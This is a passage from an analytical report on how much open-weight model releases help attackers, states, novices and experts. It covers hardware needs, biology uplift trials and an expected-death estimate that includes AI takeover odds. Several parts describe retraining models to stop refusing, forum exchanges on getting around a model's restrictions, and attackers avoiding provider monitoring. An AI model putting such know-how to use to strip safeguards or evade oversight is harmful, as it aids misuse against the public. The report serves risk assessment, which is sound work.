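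Actors without state backing can also get disguised access. Anthropic traced one platform that resold several companies' models to virologists, some of them at military institutes, in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. A China-based studio that ran fake dating apps got access through similar resellers, and criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks.

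### Secrecy

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that logging has limited how much attackers use the best models. Providers keep records, so an attacker who is discovered may lose their account and also expose their methods, goals and targets to investigators. Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 lets attackers avoid this risk, because they can retrain it to stop refusing and run it privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips.

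Anthropic's disclosures support the first half of the argument. Its investigators learned from the records of the Russian operation which families of malware the group used, and that it had spent several days reverse-engineering a drone's vision system. They published the malware names so that defenders could look for them. They also traced some of the distillation accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. In another case, a scientist who wrote progress reports with Claude deliberately kept the descriptions of toxins and viral proteins vague, presumably to guard against this kind of exposure.

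Account bans matter much less than exposure, which does lasting damage because victims remain aware of the threat once they have been warned. If an account lasts 30 days and replacing it takes three, the attacker lacks the model about 9% of the time. A private copy would remove that gap, but this would not change much.

Secrecy can make a weaker model the better choice. Suppose a downloadable model is 80% as useful to an operation as the best hosted one, and discovery would ruin the operation. A private copy is then better if the chance of discovery through the provider exceeds 20%. If the chance is 50%, and the hosted model's usefulness without discovery counts as 1, the hosted model is worth 0.5 on average and the private copy 0.8. The release therefore adds 0.3 even for an attacker who can easily get a hosted account. If the chance is 10%, the release adds nothing. The threshold falls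 as open models catch up, and is only 5% for an open model that is 95% as useful as the hosted one.

Saxe overstates the evidence when he writes that nothing can now stop attackers from doing long hacking tasks in secret. Private use still takes hardware and skill, and some hosted use leaves fewer traces than he assumes. The virologists' platform, for example, sent requests through a service that promised to keep no data, although Anthropic's automatic filter for dangerous biology still caught one request. The known state operations on Claude also show that some capable attackers accept the risk of detection.

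Anthropic can only see people who use Claude, so it is harder to know how many well-resourced actors have refused to use it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that the more sophisticated groups may choose open models to avoid such monitoring. Less sophisticated actors show signs of interest in open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes hackers on forums swapping ways around GLM-5.2's restrictions. These posts are little evidence of what intelligence agencies do, because agencies don't discuss their tools there.

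### Supply and cost

Hosted access can end suddenly for reasons unrelated to the user. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Any ministry or bank that relied on either model lost access too.

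Nobody can cut off access to a model file on the user's own machines, but the supply of new files is less secure. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's China committee, noted reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, a state that relies on Chinese releases would keep the models it had but gradually fall behind.

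Running open weights can also be cheaper than using a provider when use is heavy. A provider charges for every query, whereas an actor that runs the weights itself pays for machines and electricity, and each extra query costs very little until the machines reach capacity. The savings matter to companies that serve millions of customers. They seldom affect an intelligence agency's choice, because it spends far more on staff and secrecy than on queries.

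### Learning and building from a release

A state with good engineers but few advanced chips gains the most of any strong actor. It may never be able to train such a model itself, but it can fine-tune a released one. If no domestic lab has comparable weights to share, a foreign release may be its only way, short of theft, to get a near-frontier model that it controls.

Rival laboratories make a smaller gain. According to Particle News, Z.AI built GLM-5 with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a technique its competitor had published. An ordinary language model compares each fragment of text with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation for long documents. Sparse attention compares it with only a selection of them. Using the technique saved Z.AI some research. DeepSeek could have published the same idea in a paper and kept the weights private, so this gain comes more from publishing designs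 than from publishing models.

Laboratories also learn from the models themselves. The NSA, CISA and FBI list gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, among the models that Moonshot distilled. Moonshot didn't need a false account to use it. The agencies don't say how much it contributed, and most of the roughly eighteen models on their list are much stronger.

### Military use

Armed forces want weights because they do much of their work on networks with no connection to the internet. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that shows how researchers deal with this. One cyber-warfare unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model to run inside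 military networks. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences put a small target-recognition model on field equipment for simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. These experiments and simulations used local models and don't establish that troops use published weights.

Procurement records come closer to that. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the notices that the two House committees collected:

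- In October 2024 the military wanted Z.AI's GLM models for an office network.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for a command information system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- In May it asked for comments on a project to develop software and AI agents with four Chinese model families, all on a network without internet access.
- In July it specified DeepSeek or Qwen for medical records and clinical decisions, and DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training ground where personnel practise attacks.

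A procurement notice shows only what a buyer wants, and the committees didn't identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. The evidence therefore suggests that the military intends to deploy it, most clearly for training and office work.

Publication also may not have added much here. All these models are Chinese, and the Chinese military could probably have obtained the weights privately from their developers. The committees reported several visits to Z.AI's headquarters by people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit. From this the committees inferred, with moderate confidence, that Z.AI had a link to the unit, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. Publication makes buying simpler, since any contractor can install the model. An army in a country with no such developer gains much more, because it cannot count on DeepSeek or Alibaba to supply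 it privately.

### How far the exceptions go

An open-weight release barely matters to frontier laboratories, which pick up some ideas but few new abilities. It also adds little for a state whose own companies make the models, since that state can get them without a public release. A release does matter to a capable state that has neither the chips nor a domestic laboratory. For hackers and spies, the benefit depends on how likely a provider is to expose them and how far the open model trails the hosted one. They gain more as that gap closes.

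A single substitution rate therefore can't describe many of these actors, because the rate depends on the task. If an intelligence agency can open a disguised account this week, a release doesn't help it translate foreign newspapers. But the agency may have no adequate substitute for the model when it works on classified files. If it would find one at a rate of 0.5 per year, the release still adds 0.61 of the model's usefulness for that work after a year, which is more than the mid-sized firm gained in the earlier example.

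## What it takes to use downloaded weights

Well-resourced actors gain little from a release because they have substitutes. Many other actors have no substitute but still gain little, because they can't run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, published in July 2026, comes as 96 files totalling about 1,561 gigabytes (GB). Anyone with a fast connection and a large disk can store it, but running it requires chips with enough fast memory to hold all of it at once, software that divides the work among those chips, and someone who can keep the chips and software working.

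### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed to hold a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Many models start out with 16 bits per parameter. Developers can use a technique called quantisation to round the parameters to fewer bits, and going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives enough detail to check the calculation on a real model. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters.

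1. At 16 bits, or two bytes, each, the parameters would take up about 234 GB. That is nearly the whole memory of three 80 GB chips.
2. OpenAI stored most of them, about 114.7 billion, at 4.25 bits each. 114.7 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8 is 60.9 GB.
3. If the other 2.1 billion stay at 16 bits, they add 4.2 GB.
4. The total is about 65 GB, which matches the file size that OpenAI lists.

The model therefore fits on one 80 GB chip and leaves about 15 GB free. While running, it uses some of that space to store a record of the text so far, and each extra user adds another record.

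Most large open-weight models also use a design called a mixture of experts, which divides much of the model into parts, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (fragment of text). Moonshot AI's description of its model, *Kimi K3*, reports that K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, since the next token may need different experts. Someone with plenty of memory and modest chips can therefore run a very large model slowly. InfoQ (2025) reported that the developer Awni Hannun ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking on two Apple desktop computers at 15 tokens a second.

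### From a laptop to 64 chips

| Model | Hardware | Total chip memory |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | A computer with 16 GB of memory | 16 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | One 80 GB chip | 80 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | Eight Nvidia H200s, by Saxe's account | 1,128 GB |
| Kimi K3, minimum | Eight Nvidia B300s | 2,304 GB |
| Kimi K3, as Moonshot recommends | 64 or more chips | 18,432 GB with B300s |

K3 shows how abrupt the limit can be. At half a byte per parameter it should take 1,400 GB, but it takes 1,561 GB. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists several parts that Moonshot didn't quantise, including those that handle attention. Spheron, a cloud company, calculates that a server with eight Nvidia B200s is about 25 GB short of the memory needed, under 2% of the total, and can't load the model at all. vLLM is a free program for running language models, and its *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) puts the minimum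 at 16 B200s.

The recommendation of 64 chips is for running K3 well, and a small group can manage with fewer. Hyperstack, another cloud company, got K3 working on 32 older H100 chips the day after its release. The model could still take in a million tokens at once, and renting the chips cost $64 an hour. Hyperstack rents out that hardware, so it had an incentive to make the job look easy, but the run shows that 64 is not a minimum. A company with thousands of customers needs 64 chips more than a team of five does.

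Speed also affects what a model is good for. On 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, vLLM ran K3 at 370 tokens a second for a single user. A long job that produces a million tokens would take about 45 minutes at that speed, and more than 18 hours on the two Apple computers. The slower setup is fine for drafting letters, but much less useful for a programmer who wants to try ten approaches in an afternoon or an attacker who has to finish before a victim installs a fix.

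In the simplest case, a user with a suitable server can start K3 with a single command, using a software package that vLLM had ready on release day. Larger installations are much harder to set up. vLLM's deployment guide, *Kimi K3*, has pages of settings for different chips and networks. One wrong combination on AMD chips can corrupt the model's output without any error message, so an inexperienced user might conclude that the model is bad.

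### What narrows the gap

Renting chips by the hour avoids the large expense of buying them. At Hyperstack's price, an attacker in RAND's lowest tier, with a budget of $1,000, could run K3 for about 15 hours, and a criminal syndicate with a budget of $1 million could run it for nearly two years. Very few organised groups are therefore ruled out by money alone. But a renter still has to configure 32 chips, and leaves payment records with a company that the authorities can contact.

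A third-party host also handles the set-up and runs the model on its own chips, so the user needs only an account. The host spreads the cost over many customers and charges each for the text it processes. It can do some of the monitoring that a downloader escapes, but a user banned by one host can try another, which isn't possible if a single company controls the model. Saxe expects a black market in hosted open models, like those for malware and stolen passwords. Attackers who can't run GLM-5.2 themselves could use it, although they would have to trust a criminal with their plans.

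Models can be compressed further than the 4-bit files that many developers now publish. According to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the best open model that could run on a 128 GB MacBook Pro scored 10 on a widely used index of AI ability in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026, although the laptop's maximum memory did not change. The 2026 model was DeepSeek's V4 Flash, and someone had compressed many of its parameters to about two bits each. Such heavy rounding can damage a model, so the laptop copy may be worse than the original. Even two-bit compression would leave K3 too large for the laptop, because each parameter would have to take up less than 0.4 bits to fit the model into 128 GB.

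A small model distilled from a large one avoids that limit. In May 2025 DeepSeek published a model with about 8 billion parameters that it had distilled from its much larger R1. In Epoch AI's data, the small model scored 61% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 60% for o1-mini, a closed OpenAI model released eight months earlier. The two were nearly equal on two broader measures. DeepSeek had done the difficult work of distillation, so users only had to download the model. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 4 GB.

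Other people's work can also improve a model after its release. On K3's release day, the company Inferact gave away a small helper model that drafts several tokens ahead for K3 to check. It roughly tripled K3's speed for a single user. The altered copies that Tse and colleagues warn about spread in the same way. In each case, one capable team does the work once and thousands of less capable users benefit, so a release may be more useful to them six months later than on the first day.

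A smaller model runs on cheaper hardware, but it can be much worse at some tasks. OpenAI's two models were nearly equal on a test of fixing real software, where the larger scored 62% and the smaller 61%. On a set of difficult health conversations, the larger scored 30.0 and the smaller 10.8. On general-knowledge questions in Yoruba, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria, they scored 62% and 50%, a gap roughly twice the average across the 14 languages tested. OpenAI suggests that open models could be especially valuable in global health because of cost and privacy, but a rural clinic with a 16 GB computer would get the smaller model, which did much worse on the health conversations.

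### When frontier capability reaches a home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models running on a gaming graphics card can match the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's work on the subject, included no newer figure in late November 2026, so this estimate is still the latest. Since it was made, the largest open models have grown from about one trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion, while Nvidia's RTX 5090, the card in the estimate, still has 32 GB of memory. The best small models have also improved, so it isn't obvious whether the lag has grown or shrunk.

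Osman (2026), a practitioner, forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* that in roughly 18 months a single RTX 5090 would run a model as good as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was behind the best closed models, so his forecast implies a lag well above Epoch AI's range. This is one person's guess, but it concerns the long, multi-step work people now want these models for, while Epoch AI's estimate relied on benchmarks.

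The wait matters for counterfactual uplift because most individuals own ordinary computers. If a capability takes a year to go from running in a data centre to running on a gaming card, releasing the large model gives a hobbyist little private use for that year. The hobbyist will probably end up running a different, smaller model, which someone also has to publish.

### Whether weights are enough

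In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model unusually good at hacking, and some commentators warned of an open-weight equivalent. The researcher Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that they were overlooking most of what such a system requires. He listed three parts: the weights, the chips and software to run them, and a harness, which is the program that gives a model tools, such as a command line, and feeds the results back to it. Someone who downloaded a rival's weights would not get Anthropic's harness for Mythos with them.

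Lambert guessed that Mythos had about 8 trillion parameters and that running a model of this size would take on the order of 100 H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day. He stressed that these were rough figures. Scaling up Hyperstack's K3 installation in proportion gives 91 chips and about $4,400 a day, so his chip count seems about right, but his price may be about double what it should be. He concluded that far fewer people could run such a model than could download it, and that it would give the best attackers better tools but would not turn a teenager with an internet connection into one of them.

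Saxe expects a market to supply what the download lacks, with sellers offering harnesses as well as hosted models until the technical obstacles are gone for many kinds of attacker. The evidence on harnesses mostly supports him. K3 scored 67.5 on one set of programming tasks when Moonshot AI tested it with its own harness, and 67.3 on an independent leaderboard that used a small public harness. On another set, K3 did slightly better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with Moonshot's own product. Good general harnesses are therefore already easy to get, at least for programming. A harness specialised for breaking into networks could still make more of a difference.

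*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. If that continued, work that costs $10,000 now would cost $1,000 to $2,000 a year later. Someone who keeps running the same downloaded model would save less, because some of the drop comes from newer models that do the same work with less computation. They would benefit only from cheaper chips, better software and competition between hosts.

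Hosts can also run out of capacity. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions at K3's launch because it lacked computing power, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Supply is also growing quickly, and in November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents at 4.6 times in a year. If demand keeps growing faster than supply, prices could fall more slowly than they have, and customers with little money would be affected first.

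Lambert's argument is strongest for individuals who want to run the largest models privately. It is much weaker for a company or a criminal group, which can afford $1,500 a day and seldom needs the chips every day. The cost of finishing a job matters more to an attacker, and in one Epoch AI test an open-weight model wrote working browser exploits for roughly $1,000 each. In April Lambert expected open models to fall further behind, but after K3's launch he wrote that "frontier open-weight models are now real", as GenAI Assembling recounts. With open models this capable, the computing requirement is a larger part of what separates a downloader from a customer of the closed laboratories.

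### Why gains may peak in the middle

Commey counts access to a release like K3 as beginning only when an actor has both the weights and everything else it needs to use them. If the actor can arrange these things at the same time, access begins when the slowest one is ready. A hospital that can download K3 today, rent chips next week and hire an engineer in four months has to wait four months, and a cheaper chip contract wouldn't shorten the wait. If the hospital can't choose the chips until the engineer arrives, the time it takes to rent them is added to the four months.

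Even after that, actors differ in how much they get out of a model. The earlier formula multiplied a model's usefulness to an actor by the chance that the actor would otherwise have no substitute. Suppose the model would be worth 1 to anybody who could use it fully. Its usefulness to a particular actor is then the share of that value which the actor can convert into results. With invented numbers:

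| Actor | Chance of having no substitute | Share it can convert | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Skilled mid-sized group | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Lone novice | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 |

The mid-sized group gains about five times as much as the novice and 48 times as much as the laboratory. It has engineers and can pay for a server, but it could never have trained the model. The skills and money that help an actor use a model also help it find a substitute, so one column rises as the other falls, and their product can be largest for actors in between. These gains are per actor, so novices would gain more in total than mid-sized groups if they outnumbered those groups by more than five to one.

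Actors with middling resources may not gain the most from an open-weight release. Suppose we rank actors by resources from 0 to 1, and that an actor at level r can get a share r of the model's value and lacks a substitute with probability 1 − r. The expected gain is r × (1 − r), which is highest at 0.5. If cheap hosting lets even the poorest actor get a quarter of the value, with the share still rising steadily to 1 at the top, the peak moves down to a third. If the poorest can get half or more, they gain the most. These relationships won't be linear for real actors, but the argument for a middle peak always depends on the weakest actors being bad at using the model.

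In the table, the novice converts a tenth of the model's value and would have to convert just over half to overtake the mid-sized group. How hard that is depends on where the novice gets stuck. Suppose the novice has a 20% chance of getting the model running and, once it runs, can get half of its value. A host that does all the set-up raises that chance to 100% and the gain from 0.095 to 0.475, almost level with the group. A small model that runs on a home computer could do the same, if it were good enough for the task. So could a chatbot that walks the novice through the installation, and few providers would refuse such ordinary technical help.

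None of this helps a novice who can already run the model but fails at laboratory work nine times in ten. That person needs practice, materials or better guidance from the model, and only trials with real novices can show how much of that guidance a model provides.

Many novices can also already use a closed model, often a better one, for things like a tax form or a school project, so the 0.95 in the table is far too high for them. At 0.05, their gain would be only 0.025 even with perfect hosting. The novices whose gain could rise the most are those whom closed providers refuse or can't serve, including people with harmful plans and people in countries where the providers don't operate. For people with harmful plans, the biggest change would be a cheap host that runs a capable model with its refusals removed and doesn't screen its users.

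## Biological misuse: what novices and experts gain

Someone who wants to misuse biology needs more than the ability to run a model. They also have to get good advice from it, notice when the advice is wrong, and make the advice work in a laboratory. Researchers run uplift trials to test how much models help with this.

### How an uplift trial works

The organisers recruit people who resemble the actor they worry about and split them at random into two groups. One group can use AI models and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Both get the same tasks, and graders score the results without knowing who had a model. Because the split is random, a large difference in scores probably comes from the models.

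Organisers can report the same result in several ways. If 5% of people succeed without a model and 15% with one, the gain is 10 percentage points, the success rate has tripled, and the odds of success have risen about 3.4 times. The word "uplift" can also mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not support.

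A trial measures the average effect of certain models on certain volunteers. It can easily miss a rare participant who would have done very well. Nobody can ask volunteers to carry out an attack, so every trial uses a written or harmless substitute.

Trials also tend to overstate what an open release adds, because the comparison group usually has no AI. Outside a trial, novices could often use a hosted chatbot or an earlier open model. If models raise novices' scores by 12 points, but nine in ten novices could already use a comparable model, the release adds an average of only 1.2 points per novice.

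### Written answers

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The team came from the AI data company Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and two universities. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most did one long problem-solving or coding task. The study used leading hosted models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

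Models raised novices' statistically adjusted accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making them roughly three and a half times as accurate. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds.

On practical questions about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without AI models and 41% with them, while experts without AI scored 31%. On virology questions, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, and experts scored 22%. In molecular biology, experts scored 33%, higher than the 25% for novices with models. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so more time might have raised their scores.

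These written-test results come from ten people, and another ten might have scored much higher or lower. The models failed to help on one of the eight sets of tasks, where the assisted group scored 53% and the other group 58%. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that set, and they suspect this removed much of the advantage. If so, models help novices partly by finding the right source.

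Novices using models often did worse than the models did alone. In molecular biology, the models alone scored 49%, nearly twice as much as the novices using them. Novices were also overconfident. Those with models were right about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% sure. A mistake like this could waste weeks in a laboratory, rather than just losing a mark on a written test.

About 90% of participants with access to models gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them. For this kind of question, releasing an open-weight model as good as the hosted ones would therefore have added little in mid-2025.

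### Laboratory work

In early 2025, o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). That summer, the research group Active Site ran a trial to test whether novices could turn such answers into laboratory results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the trial.

The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course in using AI, but no instruction in laboratory work. Three core tasks modelled virus production with a harmless virus. The AI models ran without the providers' safety classifiers, so the trial is a fairly close test of the help a novice would get from an equally good open-weight model that didn't refuse.

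Four of the 77 people with models finished all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). One more success among those with models would have made the rates almost equal. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

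Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 69% of the assisted group succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The assisted group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the organisers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

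Models helped most with cell culture, which more than half of the novices could manage without them. They helped much less with assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong answers and few novices succeeded with or without them. A better chance of success at cell culture does little for someone who will still fail to assemble the DNA. Written tests hide this problem because they score each question separately.

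Many people attribute the failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing. Participants in both groups did find YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because it showed them what to do. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations with the models and finds that bad advice also contributed to the failures. It also finds that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so a new trial might show a larger gain at the task that stopped most people in 2025.

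Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* against relying on inexperience as protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The cell culture result supports them. However, 144 of the 153 participants failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks, even though the organisers had supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

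### Later trials of planning

Two trials from the second half of 2026 tested only planning. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had a pre-release frontier model from the start, some had only the internet, and some planned with the internet first and revised their plan with the model the next day. Experts then graded the plans.

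The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, found no material uplift in biology but did find it for radiological attacks, and Amazon added protections and retested the model before wider release. To count as material, the improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. The model could therefore have given some help in biology and still fallen short. Experts rated the instruction in 19% of the model-assisted biology plans as expert-level, so a model can explain things well without making the whole plan much better.

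The other trial is more relevant to open weights because it compared two open models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how 20 people without scientific training spent five hours on a plan for producing a dangerous virus. Ten used the company's new model, Beam, and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

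Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no control group using only the internet. It was also too small to rule out rare successes. If one novice in twenty could write a good plan with Beam, a group of ten would include no such person about 60% of the time. The score of 56 may have reflected luck or unusual talent, but a release reaches far more than ten people, and the misuse risk comes from the few who do well.

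### Trained teams

These trials recruited novices, so they offer only indirect evidence about trained teams. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who know the field can ask better questions, spot wrong answers and fit good advice into work they already understand. Many of their participants could not do these things, which held them back. This weakness would therefore affect a trained team much less.

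Trained teams can also use models in ways that novices can't. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can "raise the ceiling" by letting experts test and refine far more designs than before. Novices don't benefit from additional designs that they can't evaluate or make.

Whether novices or experts gain more depends on whether the gain is measured in relative or absolute terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3% and a trained team's from 40% to 55%. The novice's chance triples, while the team's rises by a factor of less than 1.4. But the team gains 15 percentage points and the novice two, so it would take more than seven novices to produce as many extra successes as one team. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Lone actors get information that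 they struggle to act on, organised groups can combine it with skills and equipment, and states may gain little in relative terms but more in absolute terms.

I would put the largest gain per actor with small trained teams, which fits the earlier argument that gains can peak in the middle.

That holds only for teams that lack a good substitute, and some plainly have one. In a September 2026 report on worrying biology research, Anthropic described five cases, all involving scientists using hosted Claude (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). James Zhang notes that Anthropic could not rule out that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

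### OpenAI's worst-case study

Benchmarks of a released model can understate its danger because a skilled user can retrain it. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger version as dangerous as it could. It produced versions that no longer refused requests and had extra training in biology or hacking, and kept them private (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

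In the study, OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have trained a model like gpt-oss from scratch. It asked whether such an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

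OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach that level. On the company's four biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. On most of OpenAI's tests, another open model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

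The comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, because OpenAI did not put the rival open models through hostile retraining. But the study could also make the model look safer than it was, because it used limited training data and simple tools and tested no human users. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged the model against a "moving target" and without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks and published no comparable evaluation.

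### What newer open models score

The study describes the alternatives available in August 2025, and open models have improved a great deal since then. In November 2026, Reflection AI published results for 13 open models, including gpt-oss-120b, on versions of the same four SecureBio tests.

| Test | Expert reference | Kimi K3 | Best of the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
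| Advanced biology problems | 14% | 47.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology, text questions only | 21.1% | 50.5% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 60% | 61% (Beam) |

All 13 models beat the expert reference in molecular biology and on human pathogens. On the pathogen test, even the weakest model scored 48%, compared with 41% for novices using the best hosted models in 2025. These tests measure knowledge and troubleshooting on paper, and the 2025 laboratory trial is a good reason not to read the scores as success rates.

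Reflection AI also measured how often the models refused 398 high-risk requests. Beam refused 65% and gpt-oss-120b 61%, but ten of the 13 models refused 36% or fewer. A novice who can't remove one model's default safeguards can therefore often switch to a model with weaker ones.

Releasing another model as good as gpt-oss would add almost nothing to this baseline. Reflection AI used the same reasoning to rate Beam's biological risk as limited. Wallace and colleagues wanted developers to consider a model's total risk too, because small additions can compound.

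### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that total. He concluded that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody releases such models and closed ones have good safeguards. This estimate covers the whole class of models, so one more release into a world that already has them would add much less.

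Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt assumed that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and guessed that the models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be worse than COVID-19. He called the estimate very uncertain because it depends heavily on how many people who are even slightly competent would try.

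The estimate of deaths from an open release may be too high. Terrorists have seldom used the cheap and damaging methods they already have, which suggests that few want to kill as many people as possible. If the safeguards on closed models sometimes fail, some of the deaths would happen even without an open release. The laboratory trial also found only modest help for novices, although it used models from 2025.

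Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives another way to check the figure. Its forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the risk of a human-caused outbreak would double. Doubling adds 0.1 percentage points only if the risk was already 0.1% a year. Someone who thinks the existing risk of a COVID-sized attack is far lower should expect far fewer deaths than Greenblatt did. Greenblatt's estimate could also be too low, since better models may help more people succeed and one well-known attack could inspire others.

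Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the harm at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large. He still thought release might do more good than harm, because it could reduce the risk of AI systems taking control from humans. Outside researchers could study and modify capable models freely, and the public would see what AI can do.

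He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and estimated that takeover and other causes would kill an expected 20% or so of humanity, about 1.6 billion people. To save 100,000 lives, a year of open release would have to reduce that toll by only one part in 16,000. If the expected toll were 1% of humanity, the reduction would have to be one part in 800. His conclusion depends on how likely one thinks such a catastrophe is, and on whether open weights reduce the danger at all.

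Critics doubted the second point. One objection was that safety researchers mostly worked with small open models and had barely used the largest ones, so developers could provide most of the benefit by releasing only small models. Greenblatt acknowledged that AI companies could also reduce the benefit of open releases by giving outside researchers better access to closed models. Open releases may even increase the risk of takeover if they help more people build powerful systems.

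He did not campaign for release, which he described as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He wanted developers to leave virology out of the training data and press for better screening of DNA orders. He expected the harms of open weights to outweigh the benefits once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, copy themselves and survive without human help, or greatly accelerate research on new biological weapons.

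## Cyberattack and defence: who gains from open models

Researchers can test a model's hacking ability more directly than its usefulness for biological misuse, because hacking can be done entirely on a computer. They give the model a program or a practice network to attack and check whether it succeeds. The same skill helps defenders, who have to find a flaw before they can fix it. The tests therefore show fairly well what a model can do, but not whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from it.

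### The UK tests of July 2026

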